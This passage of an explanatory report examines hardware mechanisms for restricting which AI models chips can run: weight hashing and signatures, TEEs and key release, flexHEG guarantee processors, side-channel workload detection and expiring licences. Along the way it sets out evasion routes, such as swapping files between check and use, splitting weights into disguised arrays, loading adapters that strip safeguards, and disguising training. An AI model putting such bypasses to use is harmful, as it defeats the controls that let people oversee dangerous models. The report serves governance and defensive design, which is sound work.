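Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose a similar system in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They work at Intel and wrote their SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs for the company's Xe GPUs. When a model is too large for the GPU's memory, their system loads and hashes one chunk at a time, freeing the memory after each, then builds a tree from the hashes. Several GPUs can also hash different parts of the model at once and combine their hashes.

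Spoczynski and Melara claim that hashing the weights on the GPU cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, and that it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The second claim can apply only to weights already in the GPU's memory. They put the fastest GPU memory at 3 terabytes per second, which is enough to read a gigabyte in a third of a millisecond. But they put the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server at 32 gigabytes per second, so loading a gigabyte onto the GPU would take about 31 milliseconds, longer than hashing it.

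A server may run the same model for days, so a startup delay of seconds or even minutes is acceptable. But if a small security chip did the hashing no faster than Sigstore's two-processor machine, a one-terabyte model would take hours to start. The GPU could do the hashing instead and send the root to the security chip for comparison, but then an owner who wanted to run a forbidden model could alter the hashing program so that it always sent the approved root. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user is honest, so their system isn't designed to prevent this.

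### Three meanings of "immutable"

Signing a file makes any change to it detectable. An intruder can still edit the weights, and the edit goes undetected until somebody checks the file against its signature again.

Read-only storage prevents edits to the stored weights. Google's Titan chip keeps its startup code in read-only memory, and a server could likewise keep its models on a write-protected drive. But the GPU calculates with a copy of the weights in its own memory, which has to be writable so that the server can load other models. The owner could also connect a different drive. Read-only storage therefore helps against an intruder on the network, but a chip meant to guard against its owner still has to check the signature.

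The strictest way to keep weights unchanged is to build them into the chip's circuits, so that there is no file to replace. Taalas, a start-up, announced a chip like this in early 2026, containing the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights. A one-terabyte model with two bytes per weight has 500 billion weights, over 60 times as many, so it would have to be spread over many such chips.

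Updating a hard-wired model means manufacturing new chips, although the manufacturer can reuse most of the design. Hard-wiring would make it very hard for an owner to run a forbidden model on the chip, but it would also make it impossible to fix the model on chips already sold if it turned out to be dangerous. If the weights are in a file, the developer can release a corrected version, and a chip with rollback protection for models could block the old one.

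### Changes between the check and the computation

A model can pass the check and then change before the GPU uses it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Sigstore's Kubernetes add-on has this gap because one program checks the model on a shared disk and exits before another starts and reads it. Anyone who can write to the disk can swap the files in between.

Spoczynski and Melara designed their system partly to close this gap, by checking the model on the same GPU that runs it. But the sample code in their paper reads the model file once to hash it and then again to load it. An attacker who replaced the file between the two reads would get his own version loaded. Their method for very large models has a similar weakness because it deletes each chunk from GPU memory after hashing it, so the server has to load the chunk again later.

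The solution is to hash the copy of the weights that the GPU will use. Gan and Ghodsi do this by hashing the weights after they reach GPU memory. With a hash tree, the GPU could instead check each piece as it arrives and keep only the pieces that pass.

Neither method covers changes made to the weights afterwards. An attacker might overwrite them by exploiting a software bug or using a malicious device that can access the GPU's memory directly. Radiation or a worn memory cell can also flip bits by accident. Researchers have deliberately flipped bits in GPU memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of cells, a technique called Rowhammer, and have shown that a single flip can ruin a model's accuracy.

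The effect of a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. If the last bit of the number 0.5 flips, it becomes about 0.504, which hardly matters. If the highest bit of its exponent flips, it becomes about 170 trillion trillion trillion. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair most accidental flips of a single bit. It doesn't stop an attacker who writes new weights through the normal route, because the memory computes correct extra bits for those too.

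The GPU could hash the weights again at regular intervals. A sample command from Spoczynski and Melara checks a running model every 30 seconds. On the 25 A6000 cards from the earlier example, each check would take about 0.45 seconds, or 1.5 percent of each interval. An attacker could still alter the weights just after one check and restore them before the next.

Checking the weights before every step would leave much less opportunity for this, but it would be very slow. A typical language model produces text one short fragment at a time, and for each fragment the GPU has to read all the weights it uses. An A6000 can read 40 gigabytes in about 0.05 seconds. Hashing them each time would add another 0.45 seconds, so the model would run at about a tenth of its normal speed.

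A faster option is to check a random selection of pieces. If the GPU checks 1 percent of the pieces each time, it will almost certainly catch an attacker who has altered 1,000 of them, but it has only a 1 percent chance of catching one who has altered a single piece, and small changes can be enough to do damage.

It may be better to stop anyone from writing to the weights. Spoczynski and Melara want to do this with Intel's TDX Connect, which would extend a trusted execution environment from the server's processor to the GPU. They list tamper-proof checking as a future capability that depends on it, while the faster hashing works on existing hardware.

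### Ordinary operations that change the hash

Developers have many innocent reasons to change a model's weights. They fine-tune a model to make it better at a particular job. They merge two models, for instance by averaging their weights, to combine their abilities. They also quantise models, storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would shrink the one-terabyte model to about 250 gigabytes.

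All of these operations invalidate the signature. The three-weight model from the first section had the weights 4, 9 and 2 and a hash of 28:

| Operation | New weights | New hash |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that changes the last weight | 4, 9, 3 | 31 |
| Lower precision, rounding to multiples of 3 | 3, 9, 3 | 30 |
| Merging by averaging with a model whose weights are 2, 5, 4 | 3, 7, 3 | 26 |

Checking the signature can't distinguish these changes from sabotage. CoSAI says the producer must create a new signature after retraining, fine-tuning, quantisation or anything else that alters the model. A later section covers whether the original developer, the person who made the change or an outside body should sign the new version.

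Saving the same weights in a different file format breaks an OMS signature because the file's bytes change. Hashing the numbers themselves instead of the files could avoid this, but Sigstore's library doesn't support it yet. Gan and Ghodsi's program hashes the weights as they appear in GPU memory, so a change of file format shouldn't affect the hash as long as the numbers and their arrangement stay the same.

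Hash trees reduce the work when only a small part of the model changes. If a developer edits one 4 MiB piece of the one-terabyte model, he has to rehash that piece and recompute the 18 hashes above it. Gan and Ghodsi's method can also produce a separate hash for each layer, which would show that someone had fine-tuned only two layers. But ordinary fine-tuning may change nearly every weight, and quantisation usually changes most of the file, so the developer has to rehash almost everything.

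### Adapters leave the signed file intact

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes what a model does without changing its original weights. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of a network has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, or about 16.8 million weights. LoRA instead trains two narrow tables of numbers. The first reduces the 4,096 inputs to, say, 8 numbers, and the second expands those to 4,096 outputs. The GPU adds the result to the layer's normal output. Together, the two tables contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as the layer.

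With three inputs of 1, the toy model's weights of 4, 9 and 2 give an output of 4 + 9 + 2 = 15. An adapter that contributes −9 on the second input reduces the output to 6. The model now behaves as if its second weight were 0, but the developer's signature is still valid because the file still contains 4, 9 and 2 and its hash is still 28.

Someone could therefore train an adapter to remove a model's safeguards and load it beside the approved weights. A chip that checked only the main weight file would allow this. Even hard-wired weights wouldn't prevent it, and Taalas designed its chip to accept LoRA adapters so that customers could customise the model.

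The chip would also have to check adapters, and signing each one separately would not be enough. Two adapters might be harmless alone but dangerous together, or an adapter might be safe with one model but not another. Spoczynski and Melara say the check should cover both the base model and the adapter, and preserve a cryptographic link between them. The OMS format could provide this link by listing both in one manifest, but then every combination would need its own signature.

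Hashing every version of a model could take a long time for companies that maintain many. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that hashing 10,000 variants averaging 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours on a conventional processor. Faster hashing would solve that problem, but if someone also had to test each variant before signing it, the tests would probably take far longer than the hashing. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model ten times in an evening would need ten signatures to try out the results.

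The rule is hardest to apply to systems that are meant to keep learning while they work. Red Hat mentions federated learning, in which many devices contribute small updates to a shared model. If one signature covers the whole model, a single update invalidates that signature. A system that updated its weights once a minute would need 1,440 signatures a day, and nobody could test the model properly between updates. An automatic signer could keep up, but its signatures would show only that the updates came from the expected source.

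The developer could instead freeze the signed weights and let the system store what it learns in an adapter or in written notes that it reads later. The signature would then stay valid no matter how much the system's behaviour changed.

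## Making computation depend on the signature

A signature check restricts which models a chip can run only if the chip cannot compute with weights that haven't passed it. This is hard because a GPU receives programs and arrays of numbers, and nothing marks an array as part of a model.

The toy model multiplies three inputs of 1 by its weights, 4, 9 and 2, and adds the results to get 15. A shop could use the same program to total a bill for three items that cost 4, 9 and 2. In both cases the server sends the GPU a program, two arrays and an address for the result, and the word "model" appears only in the name of a file on the server's disk.

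If a chip checked only files labelled as models, an operator could get around it by copying a forbidden model's weights into an array called "prices" and writing his own program to use them. If the chip compared every array with a blacklist, he could split each weight into two numbers and send them in separate arrays. For a model with the weights 4, 9 and 3, he would send 1, 5, 1 and 3, 4, 2 and have the GPU add them. The chip can't refuse all unsigned arrays either, because new data, such as a user's question to a chatbot, also arrives in unsigned arrays.

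*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several places to put a check on a chip's work. Building the check into the chip's circuits is the most secure option but takes the longest to deploy, whereas a software check is the quickest to deploy and the easiest to bypass.

### The driver and the GPU's firmware

The LessWrong proposal would put the check in CUDA, the software that receives requests to reserve memory on the GPU, copy arrays into it and start programs. CUDA normally doesn't receive the model file, because a library such as PyTorch has already opened the file and divided it into arrays.

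CUDA could hash every large array and check the result against a signed list. This would need no new hardware and could ship in an ordinary update. But even if no operator patched CUDA to remove the check, it would reject large tables of weather measurements along with unsigned network layers. It would also have to recognise approved weights after the library split them among several GPUs, which changes their hashes.

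The GPU's firmware is harder to replace because a chip with secure boot accepts only the manufacturer's firmware. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which has access to the whole chip, including the memory controllers. Firmware running on this processor could read any array in memory, regardless of how the driver labeled it. Only NVIDIA could add a check to this firmware, and outsiders would have trouble confirming that firmware on a closed chip did what NVIDIA claimed.

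Access to an array still doesn't reveal what the array is for, and there is far too much data for a small core to examine. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second between its memory and its processor, so a core inspecting a gigabyte a second would check about one three-thousandth of it. Firmware is better suited to simpler jobs, such as blocking the chip until a new authorisation arrives.

### A check inside a trusted execution environment

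A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect a checking program from the operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that even the operating system can't read the TEE's memory, and that the hardware turns off the debugging tools that could alter a program as it runs. An operator could change the checking program before starting it, but the TEE's attestation report would then show a different hash.

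Most AI work happens on a GPU, outside the main processor's TEE. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the TEE's protection to them, but *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that this mode needs a TEE on the server's main processor, based on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Anyone who relied on the check would therefore have to trust the maker of the main processor and whoever wrote the checking program, as well as NVIDIA.

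*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* builds its proof of concept on AMD's SEV-SNP because the check could not be tried in CUDA, whose code is closed. SEV-SNP protects virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a real one. It does not control what other programs send to a GPU. A check built on it can make a protected program refuse an uncertified model, but the GPU would still accept the same model from an unprotected program.

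Petrie and Aarne describe this as a general limit of TEEs, which make it hard to falsify a record of what a machine has done but don't stop a developer from running different software with no check in it. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on such records. In EQTY Lab's design, keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software on the machine at the start, and another key signs any data or code that the developer loads later. An auditor with the full logs can then confirm how the developer trained a model.

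*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the AI safety research institute MIRI, suggests requiring all use of models to go through access controls, safety filters and audit logs. A TEE could protect those programs from tampering, but they would be compulsory only if the GPU refused work from outside the TEE.

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the weights. But MIRI estimates a slowdown of several orders of magnitude, and Ammann and Dalrymple call such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. If the slowdown were a thousandfold, an answer that now takes 10 seconds would take almost three hours. The proof would also only show that an approved model was used, and wouldn't prevent anyone from using another.

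### Releasing a key only to approved machines

Developers can get more control over their own models by encrypting the weights. With NVIDIA's hardware, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and leaves the key with a service that releases it only under fixed conditions.
2. The operator starts the developer's approved program in a TEE on his server.
3. The TEE sends the service an attestation report, which includes a hash of the program.
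4. If the report is genuine and the hash is right, the service sends the key in a form that only this TEE can read.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and encrypts them again for the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a shorter route, in which the service gives the key directly to a TEE in the AI chip. The main processor then only forwards encrypted data and needs no TEE of its own. The longer route is already usable. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* is part of a reference design that uses SEV-SNP and the GPU's confidential mode to run proprietary models on customer-hosted machines.

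As a toy example, suppose the developer encrypts the weights 4, 9 and 2 by adding the secret numbers 6, 3 and 8, which gives 10, 12 and 10. An operator without the key can still load these numbers, but if all three inputs are 1, their weighted sum comes out as 32 instead of 15. The file is useless until the machine passes the check, so the GPU doesn't have to recognise or block anything.

Key release works because the operator needs a key he doesn't have. With an open-weight model he already has everything he needs, so there is no key to withhold, and the hardware would have to block a calculation that it is able to do. Key release can therefore ensure that one company's model runs only with its safety filters in place, but the same GPUs will also run any other model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that it doesn't protect the company's own model either if someone finds an unencrypted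 copy in a badly secured backup.

A manufacturer could try to use key release to block all unapproved models by building a chip that uses keys from an approving body to decrypt everything it loads. Unapproved weights would then decrypt to noise. But the chip would still have to accept users' questions without this decryption, and the operator could send unapproved weights the same way.

### A guarantee processor that controls what enters the chip

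Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are designs for inspecting everything that enters an AI chip. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described a small secure processor with an interlock that stops the AI chip from executing any instruction the secure processor hasn't marked as permitted. The 2025 version, set out in reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, calls the secure processor the guarantee processor.

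If all data and instructions have to pass through the guarantee processor, the AI chip can remain a black box, and outsiders don't need to audit NVIDIA's closed firmware. But they still have to trust the guarantee processor and the tamper-resistant enclosure around both chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the processor's design to be open source, and suggest comparing randomly chosen chips with the published plans.

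A processor near the AI chip's memory could inspect almost everything, but on an H100 it would have to keep up with 3 terabytes a second. It would have less data to handle, but could also inspect less, on the NVLink connections to nearby GPUs, which carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, or on the PCIe connection to the wider network, which carries 128. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the NVLink traffic to protect it between enclosures would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, and that encrypting all the memory traffic would take about 11 percent.

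Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for a version that a third party could develop. Data centres can already swap one manufacturer's card for another's. But a network card mainly handles traffic between servers, so a model that fits on one server could load from a local disk without passing through it. The card would also have to read the GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA supports such reads, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake them.

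Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would avoid this problem but take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of use at the frontier. The total would be 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work.

So far, little of this exists. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept made of off-the-shelf parts, for less than $5,000 a unit, though it wasn't meant to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025 there was a prototype that took detailed power measurements, but it was far from able to control what a chip may run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described flexHEG as being at an early design stage in 2026. Petrie and Aarne's plan for a working version has a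 budget of $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four main parts total at least 52 person-years, and perhaps more than 90, not counting the work of combining them.

### How the rule "run only signed weights" might work

A guarantee processor that controls the AI chip's inputs still has to determine what the chip is calculating. Petrie and Aarne prefer to make the operator declare it. Each declaration names an operation, such as multiplying two arrays, and the arrays involved. The guarantee processor links the declarations into a compute graph, which records how the chip produced each array.

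For a fixed calculation, the operator can declare the whole graph in advance. A mixture-of-experts model uses different parts of its network for different inputs, so the operator would have to declare each operation as it happened.

Since the operator might lie, the guarantee processor would recompute a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it powerful enough to check one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU. If it rechecked one result in 192 and the operator had falsified 1,000, it would have a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one. An operator who declared an approved model while running another would have to falsify nearly all of its results.

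With these parts, a rule for signed weights might work as follows:

1. The guarantee processor hashes each array that enters the chip and marks it as signed weights if the hash belongs to a signed model.
2. It marks every other array as outside data.
3. When an operation combines arrays, the guarantee processor records which outside data went into the result.
4. It permits only the operations in the program that the signer approved for that model, with a limited amount of outside data.

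The operator's split weights would fail this test because both parts (1, 5, 1 and 3, 4, 2) would enter as outside data, and the approved program would have no step that added them and used the sum as weights. An adapter would also fail unless the signer had included it.

The limit on outside data is necessary because an approved program might contain a flaw that lets the operator use that data as weights. A question of 100,000 words is less than a megabyte. At a megabyte each, the operator would need a million questions to bring in a one-terabyte model, and the guarantee processor could clear each question from memory before accepting the next. A model that analyses video would need a much higher limit, which would leave room for a small unsigned model.

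*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes something close to this rule, called irrevocably allowed workloads. Authorities would sign a model together with specific safeguards, and chips would run that combination even if their licence for other work had expired. Authorities could also approve common simulations this way. The drawback is that nobody may discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release, when the approval would be hard to withdraw.

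In Dalrymple's original, more ambitious idea for flexHEG, chips would enforce all the agreed rules themselves and never report to anyone. The 2025 report describes this as infeasible, at least at first, partly because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and nobody can yet define most safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check. A rule about signatures avoids that difficulty only by leaving the judgement to whoever signs the model.

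Keeping records for a large cluster would also be hard. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add about 10 kilobytes a second to the graph, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would add about a gigabyte a second, too much for every chip to keep a full copy for long. The signature rule should be easier to apply than most other rules, since each chip could check its own share of the weights and sign the results it passed on.

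A cruder method would give developers access to the chip only through a fixed set of commands, none of which could load unsigned weights. Petrie and Aarne expect this to prevent false alarms, but developers would have to rewrite their software to use the commands, and couldn't use any technique the commands didn't support.

### Recognising work from its behaviour

With scanning, developers would not have to declare what type of work they are running. The guarantee processor would infer it from signs such as memory use, power consumption and communication between chips. Researchers tested parts of this idea in 2026, mostly to detect hidden training.

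In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a Rogowski probe, a loop of wire that measures the current in a cable it surrounds, to make 930 five-second recordings of GPUs running 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models that weren't in its training data. The optimiser step, when the program adjusts the model's weights, made training especially easy to recognise.

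They then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. To make the test realistic, they trained an improved detector without examples of the disguise it would face. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the four disguises.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of forbidden work. It learned from recordings of the operator's declared work and flagged anything that looked different. It found all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden by alternating it with declared use of a model, typically after three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for each GPU, a cluster of 10,000 would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might be able to sort through some of these later, but a gate that stopped the chip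 at every alarm would make the cluster unusable. The recordings must also be honest, because an operator could include forbidden work in them and teach the detector to accept it.

GPUs can also supply measurements of their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, as well as 40 cases of ordinary model use and 19 unrelated programs. For comparison, it cites WAVE, a system that uses detailed performance counters to identify which model is in use, with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. WAVE adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses simpler measurements of speed and memory, and claims no cryptographic guarantee for them.

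These methods would add little to a signature check. A signed model and a copy with its safeguards removed perform the same operations in the same order, so their power use and timing should be nearly identical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that even training and ordinary use may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge.

Petrie and Aarne add that an operator who doesn't mind failing could keep changing a forbidden program until the scanner accepted it. An operator who feared being caught would be more cautious, especially if inspectors kept the logs and later rechecked them with a better scanner. A gate can't benefit from later improvements to the scanner because it has to accept or reject a program immediately.

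### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already sold GPUs that recognised and slowed down one kind of work. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't get them. On 18 February, NVIDIA announced that the driver for its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. The company said a secure handshake between the driver, chip and firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

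The card went on sale a week later. In March NVIDIA released a test driver that mistakenly included code for turning the limit off in some configurations. The signature check didn't block the driver, because NVIDIA had signed it, and owners who had a copy could keep using it. In May NVIDIA extended the limit to new versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti.

Miners then found ways around it without NVIDIA's help. By August 2021 a mining program called NBMiner could reach about 70 percent of a card's normal speed. In May 2022 the company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit no longer had much purpose.

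Ethereum mining should have been easy to detect, because the calculation was public and miners couldn't alter it much without the network rejecting their results. Someone who runs a forbidden AI model can rearrange its calculations freely as long as the answers remain useful. But the mining limit had to recognise forbidden work and let everything else run, whereas a chip that runs only approved work doesn't need to identify forbidden work, even when it has been altered to avoid detection.

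### Allow-lists and size thresholds

The strictest kind of gate would apply an allow-list to all work, so the chip would run only signed programs with signed weights. This would stop someone from running unsigned weights by disguising them as ordinary data, such as an array called "prices", but a general-purpose computer would then be limited to approved tasks.

Scientific computing would suffer greatly. An approved weather simulation could run on new measurements every day, but a physicist who corrected a line of the program would need a new signature to test the change. Approving general tools instead would defeat the purpose. Many scientific programs rely on a library that multiplies any two arrays. If the signer approved that library without restricting its inputs, an operator could use it to run a neural network one layer at a time.

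The flexHEG report suggests a compromise in which most chips in ordinary service run only signed models and simulations, while people who develop new software apply for a licence to do general computing. That might suit a company that serves one chatbot to millions of customers, but nearly every machine in a university would need the licence.

The LessWrong author's concession is to apply the rule only to powerful models. Size is the simplest measure a chip could use to identify them. The table compares an allow-list for all work with a rule that requires signatures only for neural networks over 300 gigabytes.

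| Job | Allow-list for all work | Signatures only above 300 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model of 1 TB | Runs | Runs |
| Altered copy of it at full size | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same altered copy, quantised to 250 GB | Blocked | Runs |
| A hobbyist's fine-tuned model of 16 GB | Blocked until signed | Runs |
| A simulation with 500 GB of data, which its author changed this morning | Blocked until signed | Runs if the chip can tell that it isn't a neural network |

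The rule in the last row still has the original problem, but it affects far fewer people. Most scientists could ignore the rule, and those who run very large simulations could use declared compute graphs. The flexHEG report says that they could also combine the records from all their chips to prove that none had done AI work in a given month. Researchers who study the largest models by altering their weights would need permission under either rule.

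A large model usually runs on many chips, each holding only part of the weights, so a limit has to count the whole group. The flexHEG report proposes that guarantee processors confirm which chips are connected and how fast data can leave the group. A small group with a slow enough outside connection would be exempt. The report describes restricting computing on this scale as largely futile, because anyone could get as much computing power from chips without guarantee processors.

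An operator might also split one large system into smaller models that rarely communicate, and the chips running each one would treat it as a complete model. The flexHEG report predicts that this would make the system less capable, and suggests lowering the threshold to allow for it.

A threshold could be based on the amount of computation used to train a model instead of its file size, because quantising the model doesn't change that amount. A chip can't work out the amount from the weights, but under flexHEG the weights could come with a signed record from the chips that trained them. Petrie and Aarne propose listing each chip's work separately in this record so that none is counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and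 get 5,000. Separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B give the right total of 3,000.

Weights trained on other chips would have no such record. If the rule treated them all as above the threshold, every existing open-weight model would need a signature, even the small ones. If it treated them as below the threshold, an operator could avoid the signature requirement by deleting the record.

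## Stopping the chip: reset, clock, power and licences

A failed check on a model has no effect unless some circuit then keeps the processor from working. That circuit can go in several places, because a GPU needs several things before it can calculate.

### How a GPU starts and four ways to stop it

When someone switches on a server, its GPU starts roughly like this:

1. Regulators on the circuit board convert the server's supply, often 12 or 48 volts, to the 1 volt or so that the chip's transistors need.
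2. An oscillator produces a steady beat, which circuits on the chip multiply to more than a billion cycles a second. This is the chip's clock, and its circuits take one step per cycle.
3. When the voltage and clock are stable, the board releases the reset line, and the GPU's security processor runs its first instruction.
4. After the firmware checks, the driver copies programs and data into the GPU's memory and tells the GPU to start calculating.

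A gate can hold the chip in reset, as Google's Titan does with whole boards. This is simple and thorough, but the chip loses whatever it was calculating and has to boot again afterwards.

Stopping the clock freezes the chip, which can continue from the same point when the clock restarts. But the memory has to keep its own clock, because it loses its contents unless they are refreshed many times a second.

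Cutting the power stops the whole GPU and erases the weights from its memory. An H100 can draw 700 watts, which at 1 volt is about 700 amperes, so a board would turn off the voltage regulators instead of putting a switch in the path of the current. Inside a chip, special transistors can cut the power to individual regions.

The last option is to block one function that the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data between its parts. A gate can also slow a function instead of blocking it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulated an NVIDIA A100 with several such throttles. Most of them acted on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. Cutting the usable cache to an eighth slowed the calculations for reading a user's prompt by 80 percent and those for writing the answer by 3 percent. Multiplying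 the cache's response time by eight slowed reading by 3 percent and writing by 80 percent. A gate would therefore need both throttles to slow both stages substantially.

Each throttle would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits, a negligible number on a GPU. Its setting would change within one clock cycle, although the chip's speed took 5,000 to 80,000 cycles to settle. Ma and Forzani convert the longer delay to about 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles at the A100's 1,410 megahertz take only 57 microseconds. All these results come from a simulator, and nobody has built the throttles into a GPU.

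Ma and Forzani prefer throttling to a full shutdown because a shutdown also stops harmless programs on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. But a forbidden model running at a fifth of its normal speed still gives the same answers, and an owner can recover the lost speed by using five times as many chips. Throttling is suited to cases where someone suspects a model and wants time to investigate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND design that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its performance, so a smuggler would need 100 chips to match one running at full performance.

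### On the board, in the package or on the chip

The switch can sit on the circuit board, on a separate small chip inside the GPU's package, or on the main chip. The speeds in the table are rough, except the one for the simulated throttles.

| Place | Time to act | Cost | How an owner might bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit board | Microseconds to milliseconds, as the regulators run down | Lowest, and it may not need a new GPU | Rewire the board or move the GPU to another one |
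| GPU package | Under a microsecond if it stops the clock | A new package and some changes to the main chip | Open the package without breaking the GPU |
| Main chip | One cycle, or 0.7 nanoseconds, in Ma and Forzani's design | Little space, but years of design work | Alter circuits inside the chip |

How hard a method of stopping the chip is to bypass usually matters more than how fast it works, since a model can't do much even in a millisecond. Petrie and Aarne note that signals are much harder to modify if they never leave the chip. They also point out that someone could divert GPUs from the factory before a separate security part is attached, whereas a circuit on the main chip is there from the start. They roughly guess that developers would typically tolerate a 1 to 2 percent increase in cost, or 5 percent if a regulation required it.

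Wherever the gate is, it must be able to stop the chip after it has started. A gate that worked only at boot couldn't react to a forbidden model loaded an hour later. Either the checker must be able to close the gate at any time, or the gate must close by itself unless something keeps it open.

### Permission that expires

A signal sent to disable a smuggled chip may never reach it. The chip may be in an unknown place with no internet connection, and the person who has it can block the signal. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an adversary may try to intercept or block the message that triggers their throttles.

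Most proposals therefore make the chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. Cutting such a chip off from the outside world only makes it stop sooner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the permission could be a compulsory firmware update every three months, without which the guarantee processor would block the chip.

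How long the permission lasts determines how quickly anyone can stop the chip. If every chip receives a week's permission on Sunday and a regulator finds out on Monday that a model is dangerous, the chips can keep running until the following Sunday. Shorter permissions would allow a faster response but leave honest owners less time to recover from a problem.

### Petrie's offline licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most concrete plan for using expiring licences on existing chips. It builds on earlier proposals for "offline licensing", in which a signed file lets a particular chip do a fixed amount of work. The chip doesn't need a connection to the regulator, because its owner can fetch the file and load it by hand.

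Each licence has three fields and a signature:

| Part of the licence | What the chip checks |
|---|---|
| Chip's identifier | It matches the chip's own |
| Licence number | It is higher than any number the chip has used |
| Allowance in clock cycles | It is reasonable, for instance not negative |
| Regulator's signature | It fits the contents and the regulator's public key |

Suppose chip 52 has already used licence 7. It won't accept licence 7 again, but it will accept licence 8 if that licence names chip 52. Chip 53 will reject both. If the owner loads licence 10 before licences 8 and 9, chip 52 will no longer accept 8 or 9.

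The chip follows these steps:

1. After secure boot, it looks in its memory for a valid, unused licence. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
2. It records the licence's number in memory that the owner can't easily change.
3. It adds the allowance to a meter and starts normal work.
4. The meter counts down with the clock. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

The chip records the number before it starts work so that an owner can't pull the plug halfway through and use the licence again.

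Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts about 6.8 days. Running the chip at half speed would make the licence last nearly two weeks, but the chip would do no extra work in that time. An idle chip uses up the licence as quickly as a busy one unless it slows its clock.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long somebody has used the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists other things a chip could meter, including arithmetic operations, energy, and data moved to memory or between chips. Using several meters would make tampering harder, because the chip could compare them. Separate limits could also target particular kinds of work. For example, a limit on traffic between chips would mainly affect large models that run or train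 on many chips at once.

Recording used licences may be difficult. Petrie suggests using the same kind of one-way fuses that rollback protection uses, but he guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse and covered 10^15 cycles, a chip with 100 spare fuses would run out in less than two years. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days. Restarts would use fuses too, because the chip loses the rest of its allowance when the power goes off and has to start a new licence.

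A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a request containing a new random number each time it booted. The regulator would sign that request, and an old reply would not match a later request. The chip would not need to keep a record, but it could no longer start from a licence that its owner had saved.

Saving licences is convenient, but an owner who had saved ten could keep working for more than two months after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that before issuing new licences, regulators ask for a signed report from the chip that it has used its old ones.

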